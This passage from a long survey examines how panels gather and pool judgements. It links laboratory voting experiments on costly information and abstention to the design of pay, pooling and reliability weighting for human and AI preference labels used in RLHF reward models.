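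The guarantee does not cover this case because raters in the model can learn only about the true label. Camara and colleagues point out that peer prediction can fail when people have more choice about what to learn, and that every peer prediction mechanism they know of has equilibria in which people don't report truthfully.

### When careful people disagree

Careful annotators who compare two replies from a language model may still disagree, because people want different things from a reply. This means the decision is not strictly a common-value one, and it makes careless work harder to detect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who sometimes reads an item carefully and reports a preference, and otherwise picks a reply at random. The company wants to know how often she reads carefully.

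A company usually checks an annotator's accuracy by comparing her labels with an expert's. Suppose that in each comparison of two replies, 70 percent of careful people prefer the same one. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time, while a guesser agrees 50 percent of the time. Because the difference is so small, the company would need about 156 comparisons to separate a careful annotator from a guesser by two standard errors.

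The paper instead proposes checking each annotator's choices against her own earlier ones. An annotator with stable preferences who sees the same pair twice should choose the same reply both times, however unusual her taste. A guesser repeats her choice only half the time, so in the ideal case four repeated items separate the two as well as 156 comparisons with an expert. Real annotators waver on close calls, which narrows the advantage. Self-consistency also shows only that an annotator follows a stable rule, so one who always chose the longer reply would pass every check.

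The study then compares two ways to pay for the measured quality. A binary contract adds a fixed bonus if the annotator passes a mark, and a linear contract pays in proportion to her score. With n checks, the company's shortfall from the ideal is proportional to

- 1/√(I × n × log n) under a binary contract, and
- 1/(I × n) under a linear contract,

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about the annotator's quality. Four times as many checks therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter under a linear contract, while a binary contract needs many more to achieve the same. No contract of any form can guarantee a faster rate than the linear one.

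When pay is proportional to the score, there is no pass mark for annotators to aim just above, so each improvement earns them the same amount at every level of quality. The bonus per correct answer at the start of this section also works this way. The ranking of the two schemes reverses if annotators can choose only among a few fixed levels of quality, because they then can't reduce their effort slightly. In that case, a pass mark brings the company close to the ideal exponentially fast.

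Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, combine effort and honesty in one model of pairwise comparisons. They define three properties that a good payment rule should have. One of them, Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, appears from its name to rule out the patterns in which everyone reports without looking. They also propose a rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, but have not yet proved that it has all three.

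## What people do in experiments

In the models, raters weigh the effort of looking against a small chance of deciding the outcome. Economists have used a laboratory game to test whether people do this. A computer picks a red or a blue jar at random, and each member of a group can pay to see one ball from it. Most or all of the balls match the jar's colour. The group then votes on which jar it is, without discussion, and every member earns a prize if the group is right. The price of seeing a ball represents the effort of looking.

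### Unequal costs and the right to abstain

The experiment that comes closest to testing unequal skill is in *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2017). Students in Mexico City played 25 rounds in groups of three or seven. In each round, every member privately drew a cost between 0.1 and 10 percent of the prize. Anyone who paid it saw a ball whose colour matched the jar's two times in three. Members could vote for either colour or abstain.

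Some groups decided by simple majority, with a coin toss for ties. Others used a form of unanimity in which a default colour won unless every vote cast was for the other. Theory predicts that under majority rule, members with low costs buy a signal and follow it, while the rest abstain.

| Group | Predicted to buy | Bought | Uninformed members who voted | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
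| 3, majority | 56% | 33% | 75% | 67% | 60% |
| 7, majority | 39% | 33% | 61% | 71% | 63% |
| 3, unanimity | 44–46% | 27% | 64% | 63–64% | 56% |
| 7, unanimity | 22–25% | 27% | 55% | 63–64% | 56% |

Most members who had bought no information voted anyway. If all the uninformed members had abstained, and members had still bought information as often as they did, majority groups of three would have been right about 62 percent of the time and groups of seven about 69 percent. Buying too little information therefore accounted for more than half of the shortfall in accuracy in the groups of three, while uninformed votes accounted for most of it in the groups of seven.

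Under unanimity, a single vote for the default blocks the other colour, even if the voter is uninformed. About 73 percent of members were uninformed, and in groups of seven a fifth of these uninformed members voted for the default. At those rates, about two thirds of groups of seven had at least one member who blocked the other colour without having seen a ball. If the uninformed had abstained and the informed had followed their signals, accuracy would have been about 60 percent in groups of three and 63 percent in groups of seven. Uninformed votes against the default are less clearly a mistake because, in theory, some of them can offset the rule's bias toward the default.

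Elbittar and colleagues sorted nearly all their subjects into two types. About 60 percent behaved roughly as the theory predicts, with some random errors. The other 40 percent seldom bought a signal but usually voted anyway, as if they trusted a hunch about the jar. A person with a strong enough hunch has no reason to pay for weak evidence or to abstain.

Other explanations fit only half of this behaviour. People who dislike losses would buy fewer signals, but that wouldn't lead them to vote blindly. People who overlook what they can learn from others' votes might vote blindly, but they would also buy more signals. In a group of three deciding by majority, about 76 percent of them would buy, more than twice the observed rate.

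### Compulsory votes and the quality of the evidence

In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) removed the option to abstain. The 368 participants, students in Pittsburgh, decided by simple majority in groups of 3, 7 or 13. The price of information was the same for everyone in a session, between 5 and 25 percent of the prize. The ball matched the jar 70 percent of the time in some sessions and always in others.

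| Signal accuracy | Group size | Price, % of prize | Predicted to buy | Bought | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 70% | 3 | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 70% | 3 | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 7 | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 70% | 7 | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 13 | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 3 | 8 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
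| 100% | 7 | 8 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

With perfect signals, the theory predicts behaviour well. With noisy signals, members of the larger groups bought them far more often than was in their own interest, and accuracy rose with group size, whereas the theory predicts that it falls to chance. But members of groups of three bought too few signals unless the price was very high.

The contrast between perfect and noisy signals arises partly because five of the six noisy predictions are 0 or 100 percent, so any error pushes the observed rate towards the middle. The other noisy prediction, 67 percent, was too low by 10 percentage points, and the prediction for groups of seven with perfect signals was too low by 11. In the cases that allow a fair comparison, the theory does about equally well with either kind of signal.

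The errors also cost buyers little. In a group of seven where half the members buy noisy signals, one member's vote decides the outcome only when the other six split evenly, which happens about 27 percent of the time. A signal is therefore worth about 5.5 percent of the prize to its buyer but costs 8 percent. With a one-dollar prize, the buyer lost about two and a half cents a round. The group still benefited, because members spent an average of about 4 percent of the prize on signals and their chance of winning it rose from 50 to 71 percent.

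Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of noisy choice, in which people make mistakes more often when the mistakes cost them less. Adding some risk aversion improved the fit. The model matches the average rates in most sessions but describes individuals less well. In the groups of seven with noisy signals and a price of 8 percent, 39 percent of subjects bought in all 25 rounds and 29 percent never bought. Someone who flipped a fair coin each round would buy all 25 times about once in 33 million attempts, so most of these subjects seem to have settled on a rule and kept to it.

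Some subjects may have acted as if they were deciding alone. Someone deciding alone should buy a noisy signal at any price up to 20 percent of the prize. This would fit the subjects who always bought at 5 or 8 percent, but it cannot explain why 27 percent of decisions were to buy at a price of 25 percent.

### Does the right to abstain help?

Großer and Seebauer (2013), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, compared compulsory and voluntary voting. Their 220 students in Cologne played 30 rounds under each rule, in groups of three or seven. A signal cost 25 points and was right 75 percent of the time, and the prize was 200 points.

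| Group | Predicted to buy | Bought | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Accuracy with uninformed votes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, may abstain | 32% | 35% | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| 7, may abstain | 13% | 27% | 66% | 66% | 74% |
| 3, must vote | 0% | 47% | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| 7, must vote | 0% | 38% | 50% | 69% | 78% |

For groups of three with compulsory voting, Großer and Seebauer list a second equilibrium in which 62 percent of members buy a signal. This does not follow from the usual condition that a signal must be worth at least its price to those who buy it. If the other two members guess, they split half the time, so a signal is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 200 = 25 points, which equals its price. If either of them might buy a signal, it is worth less.

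When members were allowed to abstain, about 40 percent of the uninformed ones still voted. More than half of the subjects did so at least once, so a few confused people cannot explain this. Großer and Seebauer suggest that some subjects did not see the harm in a random vote. Others may have been embarrassed to abstain, since the announced vote count showed how many members had abstained and so had probably not sought information.

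The option to abstain did not improve decisions. People bought fewer signals when they could abstain, perhaps because they saw abstaining as a harmless alternative, but many of those without a signal voted anyway. Compulsory voting was about seven percentage points more accurate in groups of three, but in groups of seven the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A single student who bought a signal and decided for everyone would have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than the average group under either rule.

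### Voters who ask for the vote

In the experiments above, the researchers imposed the vote. Mechtenberg and Tyran (2018), in *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, let some groups choose between voting and leaving the decision to an expert whose accuracy they knew. Groups of seven students in Vienna played citizens picking a company for a building project, with a mayor as the expert. If at least four members signed a petition, the group voted. Other groups faced the same sequence of votes and expert decisions without being given the choice.

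Every group that had the choice delegated to the expert when the expert was right 90 percent of the time, and voted when the expert was right 60 percent of the time. A private signal was also right 60 percent of the time, the prize was €25, and members could abstain. The table shows how many members bought a signal. The predictions are for the equilibrium with the most informed voters.

| Price of a signal | Predicted to buy | Bought, vote demanded | Bought, vote imposed |
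|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| €0.90 | 43% | 78% | 65% |
| €1.70 | 14% | 71% | 55% |

Asking for the vote raised the rate of buying information by about 15 percentage points at every price. Self-selection by eager groups cannot explain this, because every group given the choice asked for a vote when the expert was weak. Mechtenberg and Tyran argue that a successful petition led members to expect others to buy information, so they bought it too. In the models above, that expectation usually gives a self-interested rater less reason to buy, so these subjects were probably returning what they saw as a favour.

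The extra effort improved accuracy modestly. Based on the signals people bought and how they voted, groups that had demanded the vote could expect to be right about 65 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the price, compared with 63 to 65 percent for groups with an imposed vote. The signals were weak, so even if all seven members of a group were informed, the group would be right only 71 percent of the time.

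In Mechtenberg and Tyran's experiment, about 44 percent of members who had not bought a signal voted when the group had demanded the vote, and 29 percent did when it was imposed. These rates are close to the Cologne ones. Mechtenberg and Tyran call uninformed voting rare because only about 10 percent of all members voted without a signal, but most members had bought one. Boredom is unlikely to explain the uninformed votes, because members who abstained got a quiz question to answer while the others voted.

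### How firm are the two regularities?

In several conditions, subjects bought less information than theory predicts. This happened in three of the four kinds of group in Mexico City, and at the two lower prices in Pittsburgh's groups of three with noisy signals. The experiments are often read as showing that people free-ride less than predicted, but these results make that doubtful as a claim about how much people buy.

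The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people's purchases fall by less than theory predicts when a group grows from three members to seven. This was true in every comparison where theory predicts a fall.

| Experiment | Predicted change in buying, percentage points | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Elbittar and colleagues, majority | −17 | 0 |
| Elbittar and colleagues, unanimity | −21 or −22 | 0 |
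| Bhattacharya and colleagues, noisy signal, price 5% | −33 | +7 |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, noisy signal, price 8% | −100 | −7 |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, perfect signal, price 8% | −38 | −26 |
| Großer and Seebauer, may abstain | −20 | −8 |

People do respond to incentives they can see. In both Pittsburgh and Vienna, they bought less as the price rose. They seem to respond much less to the chance of casting the deciding vote, which nobody shows them and which takes some work to calculate.

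People might eventually learn to buy less with practice. In Cologne, buying declined between the first and second half of the rounds in all four conditions. In Pittsburgh, the decline was slight and could have been due to chance. In Vienna, people still bought much more than predicted in the last round.

In all three experiments that allowed abstention, between about 30 and 75 percent of participants without a signal voted anyway. But Elbittar and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, where some members received a perfectly accurate signal for free, the uninformed nearly always abstained and so avoided the swing voter's curse. A hunch may seem worth voting on when the other members have only weak evidence, or perhaps have not looked for any.

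These two habits have opposite effects on accuracy. Extra signals raise it because an informed vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and blind votes lower it by adding noise. In the Cologne groups of seven with voluntary voting, the two effects cancelled out. In theory, 13 percent of subjects buy a signal, the rest abstain and the group is right 66 percent of the time. Subjects bought signals twice as often as predicted, which would have raised accuracy to 74 percent if the uninformed had abstained. Their blind votes brought it back down to 66 percent, so accuracy matched the prediction even though behaviour did not.

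### What this means for very large panels

If people keep looking when their vote hardly matters, the coin-toss result for large panels is in trouble. Großer and Seebauer proved that, under their model of noisy choice, the share who buy settles at

1/(1 + e^(c/μ)),

where c is the price as a fraction of the prize and μ measures how noisy people's choices are. This share stays above zero however large the group becomes, so the chance of a correct decision tends to one, as in Condorcet's theorem. With their price of 0.125 and their estimate of μ = 0.06, about 11 percent would go on buying.

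The proof assumes that blind votes split evenly, but in the experiment subjects without a signal chose blue 54 percent of the time, for no reason anyone has identified. If 10,001 people had to vote, 11 percent bought a signal and the rest leaned towards blue to the same degree, blue would still get about 50.8 percent of the votes on average when the jar was yellow, and would win about 94 percent of the time. A small shared lean hardly matters in a group of seven, but in a group this large it outweighs the votes of more than a thousand informed voters.

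### When everyone hears the same expert

People can also fail to use information they already have. In *Expert information and majority decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) gave every committee member a free private signal and then showed all of them the opinion of an expert who was more accurate than any one member. The committees would have done best to give the expert's opinion some weight while still using the private signals, but subjects followed the expert far too often, and the committees lost much of what their members knew.

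The loss was greatest on large committees. Suppose the expert is right 70 percent of the time and each member's own signal is right 65 percent of the time. If everybody copies the expert, the committee is right 70 percent of the time, whatever its size. If the members ignore the expert and vote on their own signals, a committee of seven is right 80 percent of the time and a committee of fifteen is right 89 percent of the time.

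Once most members copy the expert, a single member who votes on her own signal cannot change the result. The Vienna groups chose better between an expert and a vote, but their problem was easier because the expert decided in their place and was either clearly better than the group or no better than one of its members.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The largest group in the experiments with costly signals had 13 members, while the main theorems concern panels of hundreds or thousands. The stakes were also small: a signal cost between a fraction of a cent and about 25 cents, after dividing the Vienna prices by 24 because only one of the 24 rounds counted for payment. People may be careless about such sums but think harder before spending an hour on real work. Or they may gather even less information when the work is real, since reading an engineering file takes concentration, unlike paying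 three cents.

The more serious gap concerns skill. Members in Mexico City drew a new cost each round, so nobody was reliably better than anyone else. In all four experiments on costly signals, members could either buy a signal of one fixed quality or go without. Triossi's result depends on raters who differ in ability and can choose how carefully to look, so these experiments do not test it.

A direct test would give people a task at which some are better than others, such as finding errors in a calculation. Each person would decide how long to spend on it. The researchers would first measure each person's accuracy working alone, then vary the size of the panel and record how many people stopped looking and how much less carefully the others looked.

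## Pooling human feedback for AI models

Companies that train language models buy human judgements in bulk and pool them. This resembles the voting in the earlier sections, but most annotators gain nothing when the pooled answer is right, and on many questions careful people want different answers. Each premise of the voting models therefore needs to be checked before their conclusions can be applied here.

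### How comparisons become a reward

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company fits a reward model to these choices, which gives any reply a score, and then trains the language model to produce replies with high scores. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, traces the fitting step to a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, an annotator picks A with probability

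1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If 70 percent of annotators pick A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For a single pair, A gets the higher score exactly when most annotators pick it, so the fit works like a majority vote that also records the margin.

Raters' labels can be pooled before a model is fitted or during fitting. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) describes data sets of both kinds. MultiPref has four labels for every pair of replies, so a company can take the majority label before fitting. PRISM assigns each conversation to one participant, so pooling can happen only during fitting. If thousands of pairs with one label each contrast a longer reply with a shorter one, the model learns the annotators' average preference about length. This pools the judgements of everyone who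 labelled such a pair, even if no two of them saw the same replies.

Random guesses weaken the reward without reversing it. Suppose 90 percent of careful readers prefer answer A to answer B, but annotators read carefully only 60 percent of the time and otherwise pick at random. A then gets 74 percent of the choices, and the gap between the scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05. With enough labels, the model still ranks A first. But if annotators skim legal questions and read recipes closely, training will favor good legal answers less strongly than good recipes.

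### Is there a right answer?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. Under *extension*, they answer as the system's designers would if the designers had time. Under *evidence*, they supply information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, a representative group has the standing to decide, even if the designers disagree. The examples in the table are Coyne's.

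| Question | Role of annotators | What would make an answer right | How to pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | The medical facts | Majority vote |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about preferences | The share of the community who think so | Keep the share |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension | What the designers want | Majority vote |
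| Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | Authority | Nothing apart from a fair decision | Depends on what makes the decision legitimate |

The common-value models fit the question about the dose, and also the question about tone if the annotators are trying to guess what the designers want. For the song lyrics, the answer is how opinion is divided, and a majority vote discards that information. If 60 percent of a community finds the words offensive, a large representative panel will nearly always vote that they are, and the result will omit the view of the other 40 percent.

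Annotators often can't tell which role they have. In its 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI asked annotators to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that one annotator could read this as a question about company policy and another as one about personal values. Their labels would then differ even if neither had made a mistake.

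How much disagreement is error? Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, offer a rare breakdown. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written research proposals, with four researchers for each. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Transcripts of the discussions gave these reasons for disagreement:

| Reason | Share |
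|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, missed papers and confusing text, and pooling can average out such mistakes. Others came from different expectations about facts that nobody knows yet. A fifth came from raters weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently, and more information would not settle those.

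Before discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. Pooling can still help when agreement is this low. Two independent raters who are each right 62 percent of the time also agree on 53 percent of questions, and a majority of 101 such raters would be right 99 percent of the time. But with 370 comparisons, 53 percent is also within sampling error of the 50 percent expected from guessing.

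After discussion, agreement was 49 percent across all the researchers' judgements and 68 percent among those made with strong confidence, although the higher figure is based on only 65 comparisons. Keeping only confident judgements works much like letting uninformed voters abstain.

The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. Each label comes from one confident researcher who scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers match these labels 77 percent of the time. A more conventional comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83 percent.

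### Do raters care about the outcome?

In the voting models, raters gather information because they have a stake in the group's decision. A hired annotator usually has almost no stake in it, whatever the panel's size, so only pay, supervision or pride in her work gives her a reason to examine each item carefully.

Adding annotators therefore doesn't make the others try less. Triossi's coin-toss result doesn't apply here, because it depends on effort falling as the panel grows. The ceiling on what a top-rater panel can achieve doesn't apply either, because it came from free riding.

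A flat price per label rewards speed instead of care. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built open reward models, took between ten seconds and five minutes per comparison. At 40 cents per comparison, an annotator would earn $144 an hour if each one took ten seconds, but $4.80 an hour if each took five minutes.

Companies can pay annotators for accuracy, measured with hidden test items or peer prediction, and they can supervise the work. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 professional annotators who each completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. Two of them labelled each prompt independently and had to reach 90 percent agreement. They settled differences using written guidelines rather than personal judgement, and passed the hardest cases to more senior staff. This process suits projects where annotators apply the designers' judgement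 on their behalf, but it would erase real differences in preference if the company wanted to know what people like.

Supervising annotators who produce preference labels takes experts a lot of time. Liu and colleagues calculated in *How Humans Help LLMs* that, on three of four data sets, even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reliably distinguish careful from less careful work. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to redo a few hundred of them. On the fourth data set, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer labels were enough.

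### Annotators who want to steer the model

Some annotators care what the model will say, but they may want different things. In a common-value decision, where all raters share the same goal, a strategic rater votes against her own signal only if that helps the group. But an annotator with different goals from the others may exaggerate her ratings to move the model towards her own preferences.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets out several early responses. A company can train a separate reward model for each person or each cluster of similar people. Separate models fit individual tastes better but have less data each, so Park and colleagues let them share a representation of the replies. If the company needs a single model, it can combine the individual rewards by rules from social choice theory. Park and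 colleagues also designed payments that make honest reporting the best policy for strategic annotators.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, replace payments with influence. In each round, every labeller states the probability that one reply is better than another, and the company trains on a weighted average. It then releases the model and learns from customers which reply they preferred. Each labeller's weight changes by the rule

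new weight = old weight × (1 − a × average squared error),

where the error is the gap between the stated probability and the customers' choice, coded as 1 or 0, and a is a small step size.

The labellers in this model want as much weight as possible over time. Because larger squared errors lose them more weight, they do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 70 percent chance that customers will prefer reply A. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, it is 0.30, so she can expect to lose more weight.

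With five labellers, 100 rounds and the step size that Hao and Duan recommend, a labeller with an average squared error of 0.15 ends up with about 3.4 times the weight of one with an average of 0.25. They proved that the company's total excess error, compared with following the best labeller from the start, grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so the excess per round shrinks to zero. The excess per round is not guaranteed to shrink to zero if the company uses a simple average or a median.

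The best single labeller is a modest benchmark, though, because a good combination of several can be more accurate than any of them. The method also needs customers' verdicts after each round, and it defines a labeller's accuracy as how well they predict those verdicts, so if customers like flattery, it gives more weight to labellers who approve of flattery. Hao and Duan tested the method only on randomly generated preferences.

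*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that labellers care about the final model rather than their own weight. It shows that a single strategic labeller can ruin the result of existing methods by overstating her view on a feature that affects nobody's benefit. It also proves that, with k labellers, any method that makes honesty everyone's best policy achieves at most 1/k of the possible total benefit in the worst case. This is because, by a classic theorem about voting, such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

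Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward for each annotator, taking the median on each feature, and choosing cautiously where the data leave doubt. Suppose three annotators want replies of 100, 200 and 600 words. If the company averages their requests, the third can ask for 1,500 words and raise the average from 300 to the 600 she wants. If the company takes the median, the result is 200 words whether she asks for 600 or 1,500. The method needs extra assumptions, chiefly that the model can combine features freely.

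The labellers then have little reason to lie, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of labellers and samples grow. However, their bound requires each labeller to make about a hundred times as many comparisons when there are ten times as many labellers. Hao and Duan found that medians fail because each labeller in their model wants the company to use their report, so all of them try to guess the middle.

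Optimal weights are guaranteed to give raters no reason to misreport only if the raters all want the same outcome. If they want different outcomes, a company may have to give up some benefit or pay raters to get honest answers.

### Are errors independent?

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human annotators, and often pool several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine such judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors. As with correlated experts, this limits how much extra judges can add. The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and no number of judges with the same correlation could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

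*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. In one example, ten judges compared 100 pairs of replies. Treating their 1,000 votes as independent made the difference between the replies look statistically significant (z = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52).

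Pooling also did little for accuracy in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where the median verdict of three or four judges did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven test sets.

The TASTE benchmark shows one way such errors arise. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and the others' accuracy was within sampling error of chance. One reason was that models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the prompt, although the scoring guide told them not to. Hiding the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals came from the same prompt. If every judge on a panel has this bias, a majority vote will be biased in the same way.

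### Experts and crowds

Pooling can help even though human annotators also share errors. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 percent of the items, and on 96.3 percent of those where the crowd was unanimous. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert's agreement was 0.73 with the majority and averaged 0.65 with individual crowd workers. The crowd workers' agreement with one another was 0.47.

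Experts and crowds differ more over which of two chatbot replies is better. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each of the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. These pairs are probably easier than average, yet the groups gave different labels on 23.6 percent of them, including 9.2 percent on which they chose opposite winners. Across the whole data set, the two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so expert labels are hardly a fixed standard.

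The differences between expert and crowd labels mostly cancel when averaged over enough pairs. Six models came out in the same order whether they were ranked by expert or crowd labels. Longer rankings have smaller gaps between neighbouring models, and Jha estimates that in a ranking of ten, switching from one group's labels to the other's would change at least one model's position 86 percent of the time.

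Jha expects the differences to matter more for reward models but did not train any to test this. A reward model also averages over many pairs, so random reversals should largely cancel, but systematic ones would not. If crowd workers preferred a confident tone and experts did not, a reward model trained on crowd labels would learn to reward that tone, and more crowd labels would only make it fit the crowd's preference more closely.

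AI judges can reflect one group's standards without anyone noticing. Three judges that Jha tested matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. How often a judge agrees with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the company hired.

### Estimating who is reliable

A company that knows who labelled each pair can estimate reliability along with the rewards. Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each annotator a competence β and assume that she picks A with probability

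1/(1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B))).

An annotator with β = 0 guesses, and one with a high β nearly always picks the reply with the higher score. A negative β means the annotator tends to pick the worse reply, so the method counts their choices in reverse. Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, the method estimates competence and the right answers together. Shejole and Agarwal found it robust to spammers and adversarial workers. *REALM* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning on questions with fixed answers, where standard training ignores who supplied each label.

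The gain depends on how unequal the annotators are. For close comparisons, perfect knowledge of everyone's signal quality is worth as much as multiplying the number of labels by

1 + (s/m)²,

where m is the average signal quality and s its standard deviation. If half the annotators read carefully and half guess, the right weights are worth twice as many labels. If only one in ten guesses, they are worth just 11 percent more. The company also needs enough labels from each person to estimate the weights, which rules out services where most users vote only once or twice.

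A single reliability score per annotator is not enough when skill varies by topic. Suppose three annotators each label equal numbers of questions on medicine, law and physics, and each specializes in a different one of these subjects. Each is right 90 percent of the time on her own subject and 60 percent on the other two. All three average 70 percent, so a model with one score per person weights them equally, and their majority vote is right 79 percent of the time. Sending each question only to the specialist raises accuracy to 90 percent and requires a third as many labels.

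Some projects already match raters to tasks by expertise. The Cheems team assigned prompts by annotators' expertise and track record. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, recruited separate experts for mathematics and for each of 30 academic subjects. Triossi's assumption of a single type of skill still makes sense if the company treats the raters for each subject as a separate panel.

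### Spending a fixed budget

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives a price of $0.67 for a human preference label and $0.0011 for one from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Multimodal RewardBench offered its experts $250 an hour. At that rate, an expert label that takes five minutes costs about $21, as much as 31 ordinary human labels or 19,000 AI labels.

Suppose a question has a right answer, and that an expert gives it 90 percent of the time and an ordinary annotator 65 percent of the time on average.

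| How to spend about $21 on one item | Right |
|---|---|
| One expert | 90% |
| Majority of 31 annotators with independent errors | 96% |
| Majority of 31 annotators, with 15% of items misleading most of them | 85% |

In the last row, ordinary annotators are right only 30 percent of the time on the misleading items and 71 percent on the rest. Their average accuracy is unchanged, but the majority now gets almost every misleading item wrong.

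Condorcet's theorem supports buying many cheap labels if annotators make an effort and their errors are independent. Because hired annotators don't free ride on one another, a large panel is safer here than in Triossi's model. The theorem gives no support if a plausible falsehood fools most of the annotators, and it gives very little support for adding more AI judges to the same pair. In Skywork-Reward-V2, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, whereas training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open model.

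**Fewer expert labels.** The results on top-rater panels and select crowds support collecting fewer labels, from experts, when the organiser can measure skill and the question is factual. An annotator with no stake in the outcome gains no motivation from having fewer colleagues, so the extra effort that Triossi's smaller panels induce does not apply here. Models that treat accuracy as fixed, such as Revel and colleagues', are therefore the better guide, and they often favour more than one expert. Neither choosing experts nor using several of them corrects a mistake they all tend to make.

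**Weighted labels.** The log-odds rule makes the best use of both kinds of label when accuracies are known and errors are independent. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) studies a related approach, which weights a large, noisy data set towards a small set of target comparisons, such as 3,000 on specialist prompts. In its data, AI labels matched the original human choices 68 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches are not errors, since a second person would often have disagreed with the first.

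A developer can also buy expert labels only for items on which cheaper annotators disagree. If the cheaper annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, three of them agree on 52 percent of items. Sending the rest to an expert gives an overall accuracy of 94 percent for about $12 an item, compared with 90 percent for $21 if the expert labels everything. The hate-speech study supports trusting unanimous labels when annotators have a clear definition. MultiPref suggests more caution with open-ended preferences, where unanimous crowd workers and unanimous experts sometimes chose opposite winners.

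### When a taste passes for accuracy

Selecting top raters is risky when values differ, because a test meant to measure skill can end up measuring taste. Suppose a company checks annotators against its designers' labels, and half the test items are about facts and half about style. One annotator gets 90 percent of the facts right but prefers shorter replies than the designers do, so she matches them on only 10 percent of the style items and scores 50 percent overall. Another gets 65 percent of the facts right and matches the designers on 90 percent of the style items, for a score of 77.5 percent. With a pass mark of 75 percent, the company keeps the second annotator and rejects the first, who is more accurate on facts.

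OpenAI used a soft cut-off of 75 percent agreement with its own researchers when it chose annotators for InstructGPT. Coyne considers this consistent with the company's stated aim of aligning the model with the researchers' preferences. Such a cut-off would be self-defeating for a company that claimed to represent the public. Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants instead let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement.

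Reliability models can lead to the same mistake without a test. The algorithm rates an annotator as unreliable if she consistently prefers short replies when most others prefer long ones, and it may give her little weight or even count her choices in reverse. High agreement among the remaining annotators is then not evidence of accuracy, because the company has removed those who would have disagreed. The experts behind TASTE came from two AI safety organisations, and Baig and colleagues caution that the experts' views may not represent the wider field.

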